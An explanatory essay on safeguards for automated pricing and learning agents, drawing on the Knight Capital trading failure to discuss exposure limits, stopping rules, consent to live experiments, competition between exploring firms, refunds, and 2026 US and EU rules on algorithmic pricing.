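Staged release, exposure limits and stopping rules are meant to stop an automated system from doing great damage before anyone can react. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The cause was a faulty software release rather than exploration, since Knight's system was not a learning agent.

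The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to one of eight servers. A technician didn't copy the new code to it, so it still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once activated that program. When customers' orders arrived with the switch on, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough shares to fill them. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

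In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading, so some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. The SEC reported Knight's loss but did not estimate how much other traders lost.

Knight had released the code in stages, adding it to a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the stock exchange programme that used the code didn't start until 1 August, so the early stages probably involved none of the orders that would have revealed the fault. A stage is useful only if it exposes the agent to the conditions that could cause harm and someone checks the results before the next stage.

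Warnings and limits also failed because they triggered no response. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so if the limit had been automatic, it could have stopped the trading in about a second. By the time a person began responding to an alert five seconds in, positions would have reached about $12 million.

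Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run the old program as well. Operators of learning agents often plan to return to the baseline policy if something goes wrong. They should test both that policy and the switch back to it beforehand.

The market access rule was already in force when this happened. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Firms still have trouble complying. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms that set unreasonable limits or had no adequate procedure for reversing temporary increases.

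Securities rules are an incomplete model for pricing agents because their limits mainly restrict a firm's own financial exposure. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes the US controls this way. A shop that overcharges its customers doesn't increase its own exposure, so it needs a limit on what its customers can lose.

### An exposure limit for a pricing agent

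Suppose an online grocer sells 100,000 baskets a day at a usual price of $40. Its agent can try new prices on 2% of baskets and must stay within 5% of the usual price. The most it can overcharge shoppers is

    baskets per day × share exposed × usual price × largest rise
        = 100,000 × 2% × $40 × 5%
        = $4,000 a day

If a grocer's AI agent overcharges by at most $2 on each of 2,000 baskets a day, the overcharges total at most $4,000 a day. A limit of $20,000 in total overcharges would then be reached in five days at worst.

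The grocer can calculate this limit without knowing anything about demand. As long as the grocer counts every basket offered at a trial price, the limit also covers people who leave without buying, because someone who would have paid $40 but refuses to pay $42 loses at most $2.

The limit works only if the grocer measures overcharges correctly. Discounts for some shoppers shouldn't cancel out overcharges to others. The grocer has to measure the 5% from the baseline price, because two successive rises of 5% add up to 10.25%, or $4.10 a basket. Similarly, when an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, ESMA says the firm must check the running total as well as each piece. ESMA also expects firms to prevent traders from overriding the firm's limits or getting around them by splitting up an order. A pricing agent likewise shouldn't be able to change its own limits.

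The grocer can start with a smaller share of baskets and increase it in stages:

| Share of baskets exposed | Trial baskets per day | Largest overcharge per day | Shortest time to spend $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | $200 | 100 days |
| 0.5% | 500 | $1,000 | 20 days |
| 2% | 2,000 | $4,000 | 5 days |
| 10% | 10,000 | $20,000 | 1 day |

At every stage, the budget covers 10,000 baskets at the highest price. A slow start therefore gives the grocer more time to react, but no more data for the same budget. If 90% of shoppers normally complete their purchase, chance alone typically moves that share by 3 percentage points among 100 baskets and by 0.3 points among 10,000. A day at the first stage can reveal a broken agent, but it provides too little data to detect a modest loss of customers.

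Narrowing the price range protects each shopper but makes learning more expensive. With a 1% limit, no shopper loses more than 40 cents and the budget covers 50,000 baskets. But if sales respond in proportion to price, the effect is a fifth as large as with a 5% limit, so the grocer needs 25 times as many baskets to measure it equally well. The same budget therefore buys only a fifth as much information.

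The $4,000 limit doesn't cover what rivals do. If a competitor matched the higher price on 100,000 baskets, its customers would pay up to $200,000 more in a day, ten times the grocer's entire budget. Preventing losses like these requires watching the market and being ready to stop.

### What should trigger a stop

With a stopping rule, an operator decides in advance which results will pause or end a trial. The agent's own reward is the wrong signal. As in the $5.00 shop, a rule based on profit can stop a trial that helps shoppers and let a harmful one continue. A sudden fall in profit can still reveal a malfunction, so it's worth watching as well, but the main triggers should be losses to other people:

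| Market | What to watch | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | Total overcharges, and the most that any one shopper has lost | Sales records |
| Posted prices | Whether rivals raise their prices after a trial | Published prices |
| Matching platforms | How many other clients' matches change because of the agent's request | Rerunning the matching procedure without the request |
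| Advertising auctions | How much an exploration bonus adds to the winner's price | Recalculating the price without the bonus |
| Securities | The agent's share of trading, and price changes while it trades | Market data |

The operator can calculate overcharges, changed matches and bonuses from its own records, so it can stop the agent as soon as one of them reaches its limit. Rivals' reactions and the spillovers that marketplace experiments measure are harder to separate from chance or other events, so a stopping rule based on them will sometimes end a harmless trial.

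### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

Suppose a trial does no harm, and each day the grocer tests whether shoppers in the trial abandon their baskets at an unusual rate. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the grocer tests each day's new data separately for 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If each test uses all the data so far, the tests share data and the chance falls to about 25%, still five times the intended 5%.

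The grocer can bring the false-alarm rate back to 5% by setting a higher threshold. With 20 evenly spaced checks of all the data so far, the difference has to be about 2.7 times its typical chance variation, instead of about 2 times for a single check. But a real harm must then be about a third larger to have the same chance of triggering the alarm at a given check. The grocer must also fix the number of checks in advance, or use a test designed for an unlimited number.

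Reducing false alarms can leave other people worse off, because the operator bears most of the cost of an unnecessary pause while others bear the cost of a late one. If a day's pause costs the grocer $500 and a harmful trial costs shoppers $4,000 a day, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the trial is harmful exceeds 12.5%. Scientists usually demand much stronger evidence before they accept a result.

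An operator can therefore use two thresholds. ESMA recommends a similar arrangement for trading orders, with "soft blocks" that traders can override after a warning and "hard blocks" that they can't. A pricing agent could return to its baseline prices on weak evidence until someone has reviewed the results, and stop for good on strong evidence or when the budget runs out. Restarting it after a review shouldn't refill the budget, because each pause would then allow another $20,000 of overcharges.

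### When several agents explore at once

Agents with separate limits can together cause a large loss. If ten agents on a platform can each overcharge shoppers by $4,000 a day, together they can use up a $20,000 budget in half a day. The platform should therefore give them a shared budget. FINRA has found the same weakness at firms that rely on several separate control systems without considering their combined effect.

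The overlap between sellers' trials also matters. Suppose 100,000 shoppers compare prices at two shops, and each shop shows a higher trial price to 2% of them. If the shops choose shoppers independently, only about 40 people see the higher price at both. If they choose the same shoppers, 2,000 people do and can't avoid it by switching shops. Independent random trials are safer, and rivals don't have to coordinate to run them. But they reach more people as the number of sellers grows. With ten shops, about 18% of shoppers would see at least one trial price.

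When an alarm goes off, the platform may not know which agent caused it. EU trading firms have to be able to identify the algorithm behind every order, and a platform can keep the same kind of record for trial prices. If the record doesn't identify the agent, the platform can return all ten agents to their baseline policies and restart five. If the harm comes back, one of those five is probably the cause, and the platform can keep dividing the group until it finds the agent. This takes about four rounds, but it can fail if the harm occurs only when two particular agents explore together.

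Stopping an agent can also do damage. EU firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. If ten bidding agents in an advertising auction withdrew at once, prices could collapse, so the agents should return to their usual bids instead of bidding nothing.

### Proposals for limited live tests

In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test markets in which learning agents do more than trade, for example by setting rules or deciding how contracts pay out. Early studies would use simulations and people who have agreed to take part. Pilots would then specify the contracts, limits on capital and a procedure for appeals. An agent could learn offline and then keep the same policy for the life of a contract, so that participants know which policy they face. They also ask researchers to report separately how much of any gain comes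 from better forecasts and how much is a transfer from one group to another.

Simulations by Chen and colleagues show why each stage needs its own checks, though they haven't tried this in a live market. They tested a rule that collects orders and executes them together at a single price, which should help slow traders. When all the traders were simple simulated ones, the rule turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 per episode into a gain of 9.2. When Claude models read the news for some of the traders, the rule no longer protected the slow ones.

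## Consent, disclosure and compensation

Under some proposals, live tests of learning agents would begin with people who have agreed to take part. Instacart's shoppers did not have that choice, and a plumber who loses a slot to a newcomer may not know that a trial took place.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues ask what operators owe people when software chooses the experiments. They apply three principles from research ethics: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising their risk) and justice (distributing that risk fairly). American bioethicists set out these principles in the Belmont Report of 1979, after the Tuskegee syphilis study.

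In a medical trial, a committee can review the protocol and a patient can sign it. This is harder to arrange for an epsilon-greedy pricing agent, because it has no end date and nobody knows in advance which shopper will get the next random price. Bird and colleagues warn that some of the usual safeguards may be hard to apply to autonomous experiments.

Most of the replies from computer scientists concern justice. The two-bridge example of Raghavan and colleagues, in which one group of drivers makes another worse off, grew out of this debate. Raghavan and colleagues also describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one, since the algorithm gives up the better-looking option only to benefit future users. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the same trade-off as "sacrificing the well-being of a particular person" for the possible benefit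 of later ones. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) still found little research on which groups bear the burden. Dividing the burden fairly doesn't settle the question of consent, because an operator could do so without telling anyone.

### What people in a trial are owed

Shops change their prices and layouts all the time without asking anyone. In *Experiments and Consent*, jefftk (2019) points out that consent is not customary for experiments outside medicine and academia. A post published by the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a health law centre at Harvard, goes further and argues that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than following one's intuition and imposing A on everyone. The post uses the term "A/B illusion" for objecting to the test but accepting the untested change.

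Suppose a shop has two new search pages and doesn't know which is better. One leads 5% of customers to order the wrong item, and the other leads 4% to do so. If the shop guesses and uses one page for 100,000 customers, it can expect 4,500 wrong orders. If it first tries each page on 10,000 people and then keeps the better one, it can expect about 4,100. The test spares later customers about 400 wrong orders, and the people in it face the same average risk, 4.5%, as they would have under the guess.

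This defence works as long as the shop doesn't know which page is better. Once the results favour one page, a UCB agent that goes back to the other exposes someone to a higher expected risk. The defence also depends on later customers benefiting from the results, and in a price test they may pay more instead.

The opposite view is that people may not be used without their knowledge, whatever the average result. Someone who doesn't know about a trial can't refuse it, postpone a purchase or complain. The objection is strongest where people depend on a platform for their income. Law in Action's *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* reports that platforms' experiments changed gig workers' ratings and the amount of work they received. Workers could opt in or out of such tests twenty years ago, but now they waive their rights when they create an account. Some told the researchers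 that they felt like laboratory rats.

The expectations an operator has created also matter. *The Wisdom of the Captured* discusses navigation apps and other services whose hidden practices may break such expectations. A driver who asks for the fastest route, and gets a slower one so that the app can collect data, has not received what the app offered. A shopper who sees crackers at $4.89 can at least judge the price and walk away. Secret exploration is therefore harder to defend in recommendations, rankings and matches than in posted prices.

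A third view accepts trials if the operator tells people about them or compensates people for their losses. Its main advantage is that an operator who has to pay for the harm will run only the trials whose results are worth more than the harm. But almost nobody reads a notice buried in the terms of service, and the operator can compensate only the people it can find.

### Whether competition protects people

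A rule might be unnecessary if customers left firms that experimented on them. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) study this in *Competing Bandits*, where two firms face the same bandit problem and compete on quality, not price. Users arrive one at a time and choose a firm, and only that firm learns from the result. Each firm commits to an algorithm at the start and wants as many users as possible.

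In the theoretical version, users know both algorithms and can work out what quality to expect. If every user picks the firm with the higher expected quality, however small the difference, each firm does best with a greedy algorithm. A firm that plans a trial for the next user looks slightly worse, loses that user and never gets the data. Competition then protects users from exploration, but the firms may never find the best option.

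Weaker competition changes the result. If a small share of users choose at random, an exploring firm keeps learning from them, and a sufficiently better algorithm eventually wins all the other users. But a copy of that algorithm that makes some greedy choices can still beat it. Better algorithms win more easily if users respond gradually to differences in quality.

Aridor and colleagues also ran simulations in which users judge each firm by the average result of its last 100 users. Each market had ten options and 2,000 users, and each firm first served some users without competition. The table shows the average market share of a firm using Thompson sampling, which explores, against a greedy rival:

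| Quality of the options | 20 users each before competition | 250 users | 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very good and very bad ones | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly over a middle range | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One good option and nine equal, weaker ones | 68% | 62% | 65% |

Early exploration harms a firm when some options are very bad, and the firm can lose its reputation before it has learned anything. Aridor and colleagues call this a death spiral, in which losing users leaves the firm with less data, which worsens its service and drives away more users. In the first row's market, where each firm had 20 early users, the last switch between firms came on average after only 68 of the 2,000 users. In at least half of the runs, one firm got every user from the start. When one option was clearly the best and none was terrible, exploration helped the firm from the beginning.

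Users did no better, and if anything slightly worse, as the number of greedy firms rose to 19. They did best when one firm entered early, because that firm then had an incentive to explore. In the first row's market, a greedy incumbent with a head start of 200 users lost 30% of later users to a greedy newcomer, while an incumbent using Thompson sampling lost 12%. But those first 200 users bore the early trials and had no other firm to choose.

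A few undecided users can have a similar effect, though slowly. When 10% of users chose a firm at random, the exploring firm's share of the market in the first row was 43% after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000. Without random users, its share was still about 30% after 10,000.

In the model, users can see a decline in quality, and a trial harms only the firm's own users. But Instacart's shoppers couldn't see that other people were paying less, and a displaced plumber isn't a customer who can take their business elsewhere. Competition therefore mainly discourages trials that customers notice, and gives firms no reason to avoid hidden trials or harm to bystanders.

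### Getting people to explore willingly

Platforms that only make recommendations can't force anyone to try a new option. Raghavan and colleagues cite several studies of how to persuade people to try one. These include 2014 studies by Kremer and colleagues on what a platform should reveal and by Frazier and colleagues on payments.

Suppose a platform recommends either a veteran plumber or a newcomer, and one visit reveals how good a plumber is. The veteran is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8 to a customer, and the newcomer 0 or 9. The veteran's average is 5 and the newcomer's is 4.5, so customers left to themselves all choose the veteran. The first customer hires the veteran, and only the platform sees the result.

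If the veteran turns out to be worth 2, the platform recommends the newcomer to the next customer, which is good advice. If the veteran is worth 8, the platform recommends the newcomer with 10% probability, as a trial. A customer who gets this recommendation can't tell which case applies, but the odds are ten to one that the veteran is worth 2, so following the advice gains the customer about 2 on average. The platform could raise the trial probability to 71% before customers would do better to ignore the recommendation.

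The scheme depends on secrecy, because the second customer would refuse the newcomer if they could read a review showing that the veteran is worth 8. The platform can publish its policy, so that people accept the odds, but it can't tell a particular customer that their visit is the trial. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks consent requires that knowledge. A greedy algorithm doesn't need such a scheme, and Raghavan and colleagues note that these schemes also tend to reduce performance and rely on assumptions about how people behave.

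Payment can work without hiding information from customers. The platform could reveal that the veteran is worth 8 and offer 3.5 to whoever tries the newcomer, which covers that customer's average loss. There is a 50% chance that the newcomer is worth 9, which would benefit each later customer by 1, so the payment is worthwhile for customers as a group if more than seven others follow. If the platform keeps a tenth of the benefit, the payment is worthwhile for the platform only if more than 70 follow.

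Paying people to take part in trials can attract unusual participants, whose results may not apply to everyone else, and can shift trials onto those who most need the money. The payment also goes to the customer who tries a newcomer, so the veteran who loses that job is not compensated.

### What a refund repairs

When the shop that normally charges $5.00 tried charging $5.50, its profit rose by $400 and shoppers lost $462.50. Refunding 50 cents to each of the 900 buyers costs the shop $450, which leaves its profit $50 below usual, so it ends up paying $50 for the information it gained from the trial.

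The refund doesn't reach the 50 people who would have bought at $5.00 but left. The shop can't tell them from the 50 who would not have bought at either price. It could send all 100 a 25-cent voucher, which would cost $25, twice the loss. That would probably be adequate for groceries, but a voucher does little for someone who went without medicine.

Refunds usually miss bystanders because they are based on sales records, which don't include lost sales. Amazon's DVD refunds, for example, went only to buyers. Matching and advertising platforms could do better because they can rerun their own rules to find out who lost from a trial and compensate them.

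A refund also lets the operator keep what it learned. If the shop charges the next 9,000 shoppers $5.50, it earns $3,600 more than it would have at the old price. A bill before New York's governor would instead let courts make a company give up its profits from personalised pricing and let customers claim up to $5,000 per violation, according to DLA Piper (2026), which describes the bill as it stood in May.

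### The law in December 2026

American states have mostly regulated the use of personal data in pricing, not experiments. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* advises businesses that the key distinction is which data are used to set the price. These laws therefore mostly don't cover a test that assigns prices purely at random, or an agent that learns from past sales and then charges everyone the same price. They generally do cover an agent that uses a shopper's own history to choose that shopper's price.

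New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in 2025, requires companies to tell consumers when an algorithm sets a price using their personal data, as Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *States Take Aim at Algorithmic and Surveillance Pricing* explains. The act doesn't require companies to get consent or to say that a price is a trial. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, and a federal judge dismissed a free speech challenge to the act, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*.

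Three states went further in 2026, as FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) describes:

| State law | Starts | What it restricts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and food delivery services using personal data to charge a consumer more for untaxed food | Attorney general, after 45 days to fix the problem |
| Connecticut | 1 February 2027 | Shops and delivery services using tracked personal data to set prices for a person or group; other businesses must disclose increases | Attorney general |
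| New Jersey | 1 August 2027 | Anyone using personal data in an algorithm that varies grocery prices between people or groups | Attorney general and customers |

All three exempt some discounts and loyalty schemes. Maryland also allows a personalised price if the customer consents to give data in exchange for it, which comes closest to a consent rule for pricing agents.

Random price tests may carry some legal risk. The account number or file that software uses to keep a shopper's price the same may count as personal data, even though it does not indicate what the shopper would pay. The laws' wording is ambiguous on this point, and an operator could reduce the risk by drawing a new random price at each visit.

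New Jersey customers can sue for three times their loss, but FPF notes that it is unclear how to calculate that loss. The amount depends on which price is used as the baseline. Suppose an unlawful test in New Jersey charged the same prices for crackers that the Seattle shoppers saw. A customer who paid $4.89 would have lost 20 cents if the proper price was $4.69, or 90 cents if it was the lowest test price, $3.99. Tripling those losses gives a claim of 60 cents or $2.70.

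According to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), New York's legislature passed a ban on personalised pricing in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 13 November. Seattle enacted a ban in October, and New York City's council approved one on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The state bill would go further than the laws already passed. ICSC, a trade body for shopping centres, says it would make companies disclose automated pricing that uses no personal data, along with the kinds of input that affect the price. This requirement would cover many learning agents, as well as random tests run by an automated system.

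The EU's AI Act sets much stricter conditions but applies them to far fewer systems. Article 60 of the text adopted in 2024 covers real-world tests, outside official sandboxes, of certain high-risk systems that are not yet on the market or in service. The provider needs a regulator's approval for its test plan, normally has six months to finish, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires informed consent, and participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police tests are exempt from the consent rule if asking for consent would make the test impossible, provided the test does not harm participants.

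The relevant list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, some ways of allocating work, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It doesn't include ordinary shop prices or advertising auctions, so neither a random grocery price test nor a grocer's learning agent needs consent under these articles. A new agent that ranks job applicants or assigns tasks to workers according to their behaviour could need consent. But if it keeps exploring after launch, it is no longer in a pre-market test and falls under the Act's general rules for high-risk systems instead.

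The conditions would also be difficult for a matching platform to meet. A platform can cancel a bad ranking, but it can't give back the week a worker spent on the wrong job. Only the people who take part in the test give consent, so a worker who loses a job to one of them may have no say. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so an operator planning a test should check the current text.

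### When telling people changes the result

*Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which describes a system that learns how to respond to suspected abuse on social networks, shows why operators avoid asking for consent. According to the paper, the developers couldn't know in advance whom the system would act on, so they would have had to ask every user or interrupt people at the moment of action. Users who knew about the study might have behaved differently, and volunteers might not have resembled other users. The developers relied on the agreement of the networks, a form of proxy consent that is common in large internet studies. In a price test, the equivalent would be a shop consenting on behalf of people it hopes to charge more. A consumer group or a workers' organisation would be a more credible proxy.

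Both kinds of bias can appear in the $5.00 shop. If the shop tells the people who see $5.50 that this is a trial price, and 150 of the 900 who would have bought decide to wait, sales fall by 200 instead of 50. The shop then greatly overestimates how many sales it would lose from a permanent increase. Connecticut's disclosure rule could have this effect on businesses other than shops. The required notice reads "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", so customers who see it know which group they are in.

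A general notice does less damage. The shop could tell everyone that prices will vary at random by up to 50 cents for a month, without saying who gets which price. People who see $5.50 would still have a reason to come back later in the hope of a lower price. Fixing each person's price for the month would remove that reason, but then the same people would pay more on every visit.

The shop could also explain the test afterwards and offer refunds. This avoids biasing the result but gives shoppers no chance to refuse, so it suits only small losses that money can make up for. It also works less well when repeated, because shoppers who expect a refund will buy at almost any trial price.

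Letting people opt out can bias the result against those who do. If the 50 shoppers who would refuse to pay $5.50 all leave the test, the shop finds that the higher price loses no sales and may then charge it to everyone, including them. To prevent this, the shop can count everyone who opts out as a lost sale at the higher price. In this example, that gives the correct figure of 900 sales, and people who opt out still influence the price they later pay.
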